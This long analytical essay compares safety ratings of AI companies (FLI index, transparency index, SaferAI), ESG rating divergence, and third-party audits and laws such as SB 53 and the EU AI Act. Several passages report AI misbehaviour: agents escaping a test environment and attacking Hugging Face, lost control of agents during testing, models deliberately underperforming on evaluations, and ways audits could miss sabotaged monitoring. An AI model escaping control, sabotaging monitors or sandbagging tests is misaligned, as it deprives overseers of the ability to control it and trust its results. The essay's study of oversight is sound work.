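Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website AI Lab Watch in 2024 and did most of the work on it. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) announced a version rewritten from scratch. The new version rated seven companies in seven weighted categories, including planning, sharing information about risks, preventing misuse and protecting models from theft.

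Several categories covered preparation for models more dangerous than those that existed. The security category measured whether companies were preparing to protect their models from the world's most capable hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research, and the best score was 5%. For planning, Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%.

Stein-Perlman didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, then, the site displayed so many of them. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Oliver Habryka, who had helped with the design, added that they showed readers where companies differed most. Another commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and got no answer in the thread.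 Without an answer, readers can use the scores to rank companies but not to decide whether any of them is good enough.

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site, but left open the possibility of returning or handing it over to someone else. The Future of Life Institute still used the site's records of companies' safety research in its 2026 index, though it had to add newer research itself.

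### When the rater is also a campaigner

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on how they handle risks that it also campaigns about. When the 2026 edition came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that advocates regulating AI. Another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

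Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's views. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could decline to do either without endangering anyone.

The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, gives them written grading scales, and publishes the evidence. It acknowledges that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. These measures are a reasonable answer to a charge of financial bias, but reviewers can share an outlook without money at stake.

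If the reviewers' worries about extinction distorted the results, the effect should be greatest in Existential Safety. Removing that domain from the published grades would raise the overall scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points without changing their order. Someone who rejects the institute's view of extinction risk could therefore still accept its ranking of these three companies, unless that view also influenced the grades in other domains.

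Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models guard against a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint has some basis, because one indicator is whether companies stop others from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and preventing this is very hard once the weights are public. But the grading sheets also record open weights as a form of access for safety researchers. Reviewers also faulted Mistral for not publishing a safety framework and for playing down severe risks, neither of which results from releasing weights.

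### Paperwork, gaming and safety

A scorecard based on documents can reward companies for writing good documents. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing much, so it doesn't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights.

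The institute partly makes up for this by looking at events as well as policies. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored only one point below Anthropic's, but Meta's treatment of a critic helped pull its grade down to a D+. This works only when outsiders hear about the events, so a company that silenced its employees completely would have a clean record.

Companies may also aim for points instead of safety, taking the easy steps and skipping the harder ones. The Future of Life Institute lists steps that could improve each company's future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these are worth taking regardless of the score, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, which lets employees and outsiders see what protection the company has promised.

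Changing the indicators often would make such gaming harder, but it would also spoil comparisons between years, as it did for the Transparency Index. The institute has mostly kept its indicators and lets reviewers choose the weights. This prevents a company from calculating in advance how much a new document will help, but it also leaves outsiders unable to recalculate the company's grade.

A company can also score highly for transparency without its models being safe. IBM received 95 out of 100 from Wan and colleagues, the highest score in the index's history, partly by disclosing how much energy and water it used to train its model. The score does not measure whether the model would help a terrorist. xAI began publishing the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, Grok, after two unauthorised changes to them, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements. Publication let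 outsiders inspect the instructions, but it did not guarantee that xAI ran Grok well.

Wan and colleagues value transparency because it helps outsiders hold companies to account and reduce harm, but they don't claim to measure safety. Only four of the 13 companies tested their flagship model for risks before release and published the results when they released it. Outsiders had much less evidence for judging safety at the other nine.

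### Do ratings change what companies do?

The best evidence that ratings change companies' conduct is about disclosure. In 2024 the Transparency Index team began asking companies to file reports instead of searching for all the information itself. Every company assessed in both 2023 and 2024 published something new, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Three of them earned about half their points from new disclosures. Wan and colleagues add that companies developed internal processes for preparing the reports.

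The index clearly prompted these disclosures, since the companies made them in reports the team had requested. Some were substantial, with companies revealing for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. Others involved no change in conduct, such as several companies' statements that they didn't use human labour to create training data.

Wan and colleagues' index may also have led companies to disclose more about security. Wang and colleagues, who checked the White House commitments, found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about how they protected model weights. Wan and colleagues later found that eight of their 13 companies disclosed such measures, which they attribute partly to their index. The two studies covered different companies and applied different standards, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure the index's effect.

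The share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Anthropic and Mistral filed reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to seek very high ones. If so, a scorecard may push the worst companies to improve but have little effect on those in the middle.

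There is less evidence that ratings change safety practices. The Future of Life Institute hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and he took the growing number of responses as a sign that companies care. But answering a survey takes little effort, and xAI answered in 2025 and then stopped.

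Meta is a more promising case. Since receiving a failing grade in 2024, it has published a more detailed safety framework and told the institute that it was writing a procedure for employees to report catastrophic risks. But California now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for such reports, and the institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Meta might have made these changes without the grade. A more convincing case would be a company that made an expensive change after a bad grade, before any law required it, while similar ungraded companies did not.

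The pressure seems weak where the stakes are highest. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause, yet it kept its C+ and first place.

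## Why ratings of the same company differ

Four of the ratings discussed so far cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so readers can compare these ratings directly. The raters looked at different things, and the newest evidence is about a year and a half newer than the oldest.

| | White House study | Framework study | AI Safety Index | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Wang and colleagues | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute | Wan and colleagues |
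| What they rated | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 promises | The text of the safety framework | Policies, conduct and test results in six domains | Disclosures about the company and its main model |
| Date of evidence | To the end of 2024 | Before February 2026 | To June 2026 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | 2.66 out of 4.3 (C+) | 46 out of 100 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | 2.28 (C) | 35 |
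| Google or Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 20% | 2.01 (C) | 41 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) | 31 |

Ratings of the same company can differ because they were made at different times. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which still contained the promise to pause. Anthropic had dropped that promise by the time the Future of Life Institute graded the company.

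The same index can also rank companies differently over time. According to Stanford CRFM, Meta ranked highest of these four companies in the 2023 transparency index, followed by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By 2025 the order had reversed. In between, companies changed what they disclosed, and the raters changed most of the questions.

### The order of the companies

One can measure how closely two ratings agree on order by checking, for each pair of companies, whether the same one ranks higher in both. Four companies make six pairs. Anthropic ranks above Google and Meta in all four ratings, and OpenAI ranks above Meta in all four. On each of the other three pairs, one rating differs from the rest. Wang and colleagues put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, and Wan and colleagues put Google ahead of OpenAI.

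Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement, is the number of pairs that two raters order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The Future of Life Institute disagrees with each of the other raters on one pair, which gives (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Any two of the others disagree on two pairs, which gives (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. The average over all six combinations of raters is 0.5.

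Four companies are too few for this apparent moderate agreement to show much. They can be ordered in only 24 ways, and four of those match any given rating on at least five of the six pairs, so a random order would reach 0.67 or better one time in six. The agreement among all four ratings is harder to attribute to chance, since four random orders would agree this well only about once in 70 tries.

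Even that calculation assumes that the raters worked independently, but they were not fully independent. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani helped write both the White House study and the transparency index, and Wang and colleagues based their method on the index's first edition. The Future of Life Institute sorts its questions about safety frameworks under the same four headings that SaferAI uses. All four ratings also depend heavily on what companies publish, which favors companies that document their work well.

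The gaps behind the three disagreements are small. OpenAI leads Anthropic in the White House study by one question out of 30, and the two scorers had initially disagreed on about seven questions per company. Meta leads Google DeepMind by one percentage point. Google's six-point lead over OpenAI on transparency is smaller than the average 9.7 points companies gained after seeing their draft scores. A cautious reader could accept the three comparisons on which all raters agree and leave the others open.

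### How good any of them is

The ratings agree much less on how good the companies are. Meta's 67% is the lowest of the four scores in the White House study, but it is higher than any of these companies scored in the other three ratings. The highest score in those three is Anthropic's 2.66 in the AI Safety Index, which is 62% of the maximum. If a government department bought only from developers that scored at least 50%, all four would qualify under the White House study, only Anthropic and OpenAI under the AI Safety Index, and none under the other two.

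OpenAI is the clearest case of disagreement. Wang and colleagues gave it 83%, while SaferAI gave it 33%. Newer evidence is unlikely to be the main reason for such low marks, because OpenAI got only a D+ in the first AI Safety Index, according to Tom's Guide. That index came out in 2024, the last year from which Wang and colleagues took evidence.

The two percentages measure different things. Wang and colleagues found enough public evidence on 25 of their 30 questions about OpenAI's promises, while SaferAI rated the company's framework against a demanding ideal.

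The White House study and SaferAI rated red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, in different ways. A company could earn points in the White House study by documenting that it had done some. SaferAI rated whether the company's framework committed it to open-ended red-teaming, which looks for dangers nobody has listed yet, and no company scored above 10%. A company that does a lot of red-teaming can therefore still score low with SaferAI if its framework doesn't commit it to the open-ended kind.

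Both figures can therefore be accurate. Neither shows whether OpenAI is good enough, because that depends on a threshold, which someone has to choose and defend separately for each rating.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had a similar problem for longer. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings grade companies on matters such as pollution, labour practices and corruption. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these ratings for 924 companies. The correlation between two ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Credit ratings, which all estimate how likely a borrower is to default, have a correlation of about 0.99.

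Berg and colleagues treat a rating as a weighted sum:

$$R_{fk} = \sum_{j} w_{kj}\,C_{fkj}$$

Here $R_{fk}$ is the rating that rater $k$ gives to company $f$. $C_{fkj}$ is the score the rater gives the company in category $j$, such as water use, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight the rater puts on that category. Two raters can therefore disagree about a company for three reasons:

- Scope: they cover different categories. One counts lobbying and the other ignores it.
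- Measurement: they score the same category differently. One judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits.
- Weight: they give the same category different importance.

To separate these, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 shared categories and estimated each rater's weights from its published ratings. For any two raters, they first set aside the categories that only one of them covered, and counted the difference these made as scope. For the shared categories, they gave both raters the same weights, $w^*_j$, so that any remaining difference had to come from the scores. For raters $a$ and $b$, the part due to measurement is

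$$\sum_{j\ \text{shared}} w^*_j\,(C_{faj} - C_{fbj})$$

The rest of the divergence came from the raters' different weights. On average across all pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

The split varied widely between pairs of ratings. Scope accounted for 81% of the divergence between two ratings from the same provider, MSCI, which probably used similar data to cover different topics. A different method of calculating the split made scope as important as measurement, although weight stayed minor. The researchers also had to judge which indicators measured the same thing. If they had matched only identical indicators, all of the divergence would have counted as scope.

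Some of the measurement differences concerned plain facts. Whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people is a matter of public record, yet two raters' scores on this question had a correlation of only 0.59.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that analysts specialise in particular companies and let a general impression affect every score. Another is that some raters mark a company down whenever it leaves a question unanswered, whatever the company does in practice.

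"Aggregate Confusion" describes differences in scope and weight as legitimate, because the people who use ratings care about different things. It describes differences in measurement as more troubling, at least if ratings are supposed to rest on facts that anyone could check.

### Applying the three categories to AI companies

Nobody can calculate such shares for the four AI ratings, because the ratings cover too few of the same companies and the Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. But the same distinctions help explain particular disagreements.

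Wan and colleagues seem to have ranked Google above OpenAI because their ratings covered more than risks and safeguards. Google disclosed more than OpenAI about its training data and how it released its model. On the ten indicators about risks and safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned seven points, Google three and Meta one. Counting only those ten would put the companies in the same order as the Future of Life Institute did, except that Anthropic and OpenAI would tie for first.

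SaferAI also attributes its most surprising result mainly to scope. It scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch scored Meta at 5% and Google DeepMind at 20%. SaferAI looked only at commitments in the frameworks, whereas other raters also considered things like safety research and the documents published with each model. It found that Meta's framework committed the company more explicitly to modelling how a danger could lead to harm, and gave more detail about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relied more on wording that left the company free to choose.

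This explanation fits AI Lab Watch well. Stein-Perlman scored companies on things like planning for dangerous models, where Google DeepMind got 26% and Meta got 0%. It fits the AI Safety Index less well, because the Future of Life Institute grades frameworks as a separate domain and still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The institute used later evidence, including Google DeepMind's updated framework. In the index's December 2025 edition, it had called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive but criticised it for setting the level of danger that triggers safeguards too high.

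Scores can also differ when the questions are nearly the same. A scoring sheet from July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), has much the same headings as the equivalent part of SaferAI's study. Meta scored 33% on that sheet and 23% in SaferAI's study, while Google DeepMind scored 17% and 22%. The frameworks may have changed in the meantime, or the scorers may have read them differently. Governance scores differed less, with those in the companion sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), falling within four percentage points of SaferAI's for all four companies.

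Ratings of the same company can seem to conflict because they were made at different times. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade for risk assessment, a C+. That seems to conflict with the transparency index, where Google earned one of the five points for disclosures about risk and the other two companies earned three each. But Wan and colleagues were scoring 2025 models, and the two ratings were closer that year. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C-, below both of the other companies.

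The effect of weights is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a rater scores two companies out of 100 for testing and for disclosure:

| | Testing | Disclosure | Total with equal weights | Total if disclosure counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 52 |
| Company B | 50 | 60 | 55 | 57 |

Company A ranks higher if the two categories count equally, but Company B does if disclosure counts for more than 60% of the total, even though neither company has changed its behavior.

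Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study depends on how the categories are weighted. Meta scored higher for identifying risks (23% to 22%), analysing them (27% to 21%) and governance (15% to 12%). Google DeepMind scored higher for reducing risks (27% to 20%). Google DeepMind would lead if reducing risks counted for more than about 32% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three categories shared the rest equally. A reader who thinks reducing risks matters somewhat more than the other categories could reasonably choose such a weight.

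Other results would stay the same under almost any choice of weights. In the transparency index, Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI didn't, while OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic didn't, one for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and one for its policy on keeping users' data. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if those two points counted for more than the other 13 combined. The Future of Life Institute graded Google DeepMind above Meta in all six domains, so no reweighting of the domains could reverse their order. Weights matter little when one company does better at nearly everything, which may partly explain why they mattered so little in the ESG ratings.

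### Whether to publish a single grade

A single grade is useful to people who won't read the evidence behind it. A journalist can report that a company got a D+, and an executive has to explain the D+ to staff and customers. A company could more easily pick out a flattering result if it had dozens of separate scores. Conflicting ratings create the same opportunity, since OpenAI can quote its 83% and Meta can say that it beat Google DeepMind.

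Berg and colleagues argue that conflicting ratings also give companies mixed signals about which changes raters will reward, so companies may invest too little in improving. An AI developer that strengthened its framework to raise its SaferAI rating would not score higher in the transparency index unless it also disclosed something new.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) reject the idea of resolving disagreement among ESG ratings by having everyone use the same one, because this would lock in an imperfect measure, let companies manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. The argument seems at least as strong for AI, where raters are still working out what to measure. But it applies only to imposing one rating on everyone, so a rater could accept it and still publish an overall grade.

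Averaging the existing ratings is another option, but the four in the table measure different things, so their average would have no clear meaning. Averaging would cancel out some random errors if the raters were trying to measure the same thing, but it wouldn't remove errors they share, such as overrating companies that publish a lot.

The main objection to a single grade is that people trust a company to do particular things. Wang and colleagues gave Meta 67% overall but zero for protecting its model weights. Only three of the 30 questions concerned the weights, so failing all of them lowered Meta's score by ten percentage points. Meta gives away the weights of many of its models, so some readers would ignore the zero, while others would consider it the most important score. The overall figure already reflects a decision about how much the zero should count, which readers can't see from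 the figure alone.

People can also mistake a company's grade for a judgement of its products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the index doesn't certify how safely individual models perform, and suggests using it to judge how suppliers govern themselves.

Raters can keep overall grades despite these objections, but the objections are a reason to publish the category scores and weights too, so that readers can apply their own priorities. Wang and colleagues released the information behind their scores and noted that others could use it to score the companies by different criteria. Raters could also report which parts of a ranking depend on their choice of weights. For example, SaferAI could have told readers that no modest change in the weights would erase Anthropic's lead over Meta, but that a modest change could erase Meta's lead over Google DeepMind.

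## How audits and laws can check what companies say

Most ratings of AI companies depend on what the companies publish, so they aren't reliable evidence that a company is as careful as its documents suggest. Checking this usually requires information the company keeps private. An outside auditor can get access to that information if the company agrees, and a government can sometimes demand it.

### Claims that outsiders can check

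In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and 58 co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a paper about verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough for outsiders to gather evidence on whether they are true. An example is "We tested this model's hacking abilities before release, and it scored below our limit", whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check.

They proposed ten ways to make such claims possible. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) summarised and updated seven of them. By 2019, more than 80 organisations had adopted principles for ethical AI, but these often lacked guidance on how to apply them. Avin and colleagues wanted developers to be able to earn trust only if they deserved it.

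Under four of the seven mechanisms, developers would use red-teaming, keep records of how they built each system (an audit trail), make models' decisions easier to explain, and use training methods that protect private data. The other three give outsiders a reason to look for problems and a way to report them: third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and a system for sharing information about accidents. The three mechanisms that appeared only in the 2020 report concerned hardware and computing power. One was to measure exactly how much computing power a project uses.

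Companies have adopted some ways of checking their claims more than others. Red-teaming became common enough that sixteen companies promised the White House they would do it. Twitter paid people to find bias in its image-cropping tool in 2021, and OpenAI now rewards outsiders who report flaws. Avin and colleagues suggested that governments might make companies report incidents. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Privacy techniques could let outsiders test a model without seeing its weights or revealing their questions, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this only on small systems not in commercial use.

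Third-party auditing developed more slowly. Brundage returned to it with 47 co-authors in January 2026.

### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as verifying a company's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

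A company can do well when an auditor verifies its claims and badly when the auditor evaluates its practices against a standard. For example, it might truthfully report that a model passed its biological tests, although the tests were too easy to reveal a danger. An auditor who only verified the claim would confirm it. To discover the problem, the auditor would have to evaluate the tests against a good standard. But verification has an advantage where people disagree about standards, because the claim determines what the auditor has to check.

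Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, since an auditor can be right about one product and still misjudge the company. A company may have fewer safeguards on the models it uses internally than on its public ones. It may loosen a filter the week after the audit, or protect its product well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Even a completely accurate audit of the models OpenAI was selling at the time could have missed this danger.

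The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they might conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | They found no evidence of a particular danger in the time they had | More skilled testers might find it, or the company might have misled them |
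| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Test logs, samples of training data, records of decisions, staff from several departments | They reproduced the company's results, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden models, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, and major decisions as the company makes them | The company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring, or several parties colluding |
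| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including tamper-evident records from the hardware and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of advanced models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily. The fourth level is partly for tasks such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where the results would have to convince people who expect the other side to lie.

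### One claim through an audit

Suppose a company announces that its new model can't reliably help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack, and that the company followed its own safety rules before releasing the model.

A first-level team has a few weeks to switch off the model's safety filters and try to get it to attack test systems, using questions the company has never seen. If the attempts fail, the team can report that it found no evidence of the ability. This is weaker than the company's claim, because the team may not have known how to bring out the ability, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. The team relies mostly on what the company tells it to judge whether the company followed its rules.

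A second-level team can test both halves of the claim. It reruns a sample of the company's tests to see whether the results match and whether the company left out unfavourable ones. It also checks that the model it is testing is the one customers use. To check the release, it reads the checklists and approval records, then asks staff whether the release happened as recorded. Interviews are useful only if staff feel free to talk, so the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is relevant to auditors.

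Even if both halves of the claim are true, the company may be running a more dangerous model that it hasn't mentioned. At the third level, auditors look for such a model by checking how the company used its computing power. If they can't explain a large share of it, someone may have trained a model in secret. At the fourth level, they also consider whether the company has falsified its computing records.

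Before publishing, the auditors show the company a draft so that it can correct factual errors, and they record its objections. In the final report, they state what they examined, what they left out and why, and how confident they are. Their conclusion should lapse if the company materially changes the model or its safeguards.

An audit could have helped with part of the 2025 dispute over Anthropic. An auditor could have examined the non-public information that one employee cited against Samin and, without publishing it, reported whether it supported the employee. An audit would have been less useful for establishing what Dario Amodei privately told investors years earlier.

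### The audits so far

In their January paper, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. They also counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at their lowest level. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model might secretly undermine the work people give it. Three of the paper's authors worked at METR, so readers may want to give that classification a little less weight. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had also tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed.

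The access has since deepened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The company said that some evidence about its models would help criminals or competitors if made public, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their reasoning. This access could support second-level conclusions, depending on which records METR examines.

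Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026) reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks on site at OpenAI and found gaps in its monitoring of AI agents, though OpenAI redacted much of their report. A rating based on public documents could not have found these gaps.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. An observer who checked the agreements only against the accord might therefore credit OpenAI with keeping its word and miss the shortfall Mowshowitz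 alleges.

Six companies signed that accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract, long before an audit produced any findings about its safety. Lawmakers in California want to go further and place independent auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

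### California's duty to follow one's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe this approach. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check what they say.

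In February the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first accusations under the law. It said OpenAI had broken the law when releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026).

A second accusation, made in September, shows more clearly what the law adds. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a framework in May to meet the new requirement. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra with documents that didn't mention the tiers. OpenAI had assessed both models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project doesn't include an assessment of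 loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the older policy the foundation of its approach and said the newer one explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

Without the law, this dispute could have gone the same way as the one over OpenAI's pledge of computing power, with each side defending its own reading of a promise. Under SB 53, the charge can be split into questions that someone can answer. Anyone can read the framework to check whether it calls for the tiers, and can see that the published documents lack them. Investigators could ask for OpenAI's records to find out whether it assigned tiers internally. A court could decide the legal questions of whether internal tiers would be enough and whether the older assessments could take the place of tiers. If the court agreed with OpenAI, people who distrust the company could still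 criticise its framework, but they would have less reason to say that it broke the law.

SB 53 checks whether OpenAI followed its own rules, which doesn't establish whether OpenAI is safe. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Nobody could have made this accusation if OpenAI had never mentioned tiers. A clean record under SB 53 is therefore a poor basis for comparing developers that wrote different rules.

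SB 53 also didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the stronger bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

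When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, it relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested such models under strict control, but broke its internal policies and missed signs that the agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

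These allegations have not been tested in court. But the figure of 80 came out because a public authority was investigating. The complaint also shows the limits of the power to investigate, since it alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

### Europe's common text

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that turns these duties into more detailed commitments. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

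Because no single developer wrote the Code, it comes closer than SB 53 to a standard for comparing companies. It also covers more than the laws in California and New York. Brundage and colleagues found that the Code fully addresses deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems and information security, and partly addresses harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The state laws fully address only information security, and do not cover harms such as emotional dependence.

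The Commission couldn't enforce the rules for these models until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

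So far, the Commission has mostly asked companies for information about themselves. Three civil society groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check things like computing use and test results. Building that capacity may take a while, because the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese news outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

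### Objections to relying on audits

Auditors have a reason to please the companies that choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as a warning against auditors depending on a few large clients. They propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that auditing firms disclose their financial ties and avoid relying heavily on one client, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They also say that payment should never depend on the result. They admit that these rules aren't enough, because an auditor may still hope for repeat business, so they want other ways of paying auditors. From the third level up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

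Taking no money doesn't make an auditor fully independent either, because auditors, like other safety researchers, may hold back criticism to keep their access to models. The field is also small. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff helped write the proposal for how audits should work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that also has links to Anthropic's leaders. Bringing in firms from outside that circle, such as Accenture, might reassure these critics. But Brundage and colleagues want auditing kept strictly separate from consulting, which is Accenture's main business.

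Secrecy is harder to avoid. The public can't see the evidence that makes an audit worth having, and a company that controls the redactions could remove the worst findings. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. Auditors would hold it against a company if it refused access without a good reason. This is a reasonable compromise, though the public must trust the auditor instead of the company. Avin and colleagues warned in 2021 that audits can add to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences. At present, a company that fails a voluntary audit may face only embarrassment.

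Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and Brundage and colleagues accept that no generally agreed criteria exist. This is a strong reason to distrust any auditor who certifies that a model is safe, but it matters less for verifying a company's claims. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, or whether its monitoring covers all its agents, without a mature science of AI risk.

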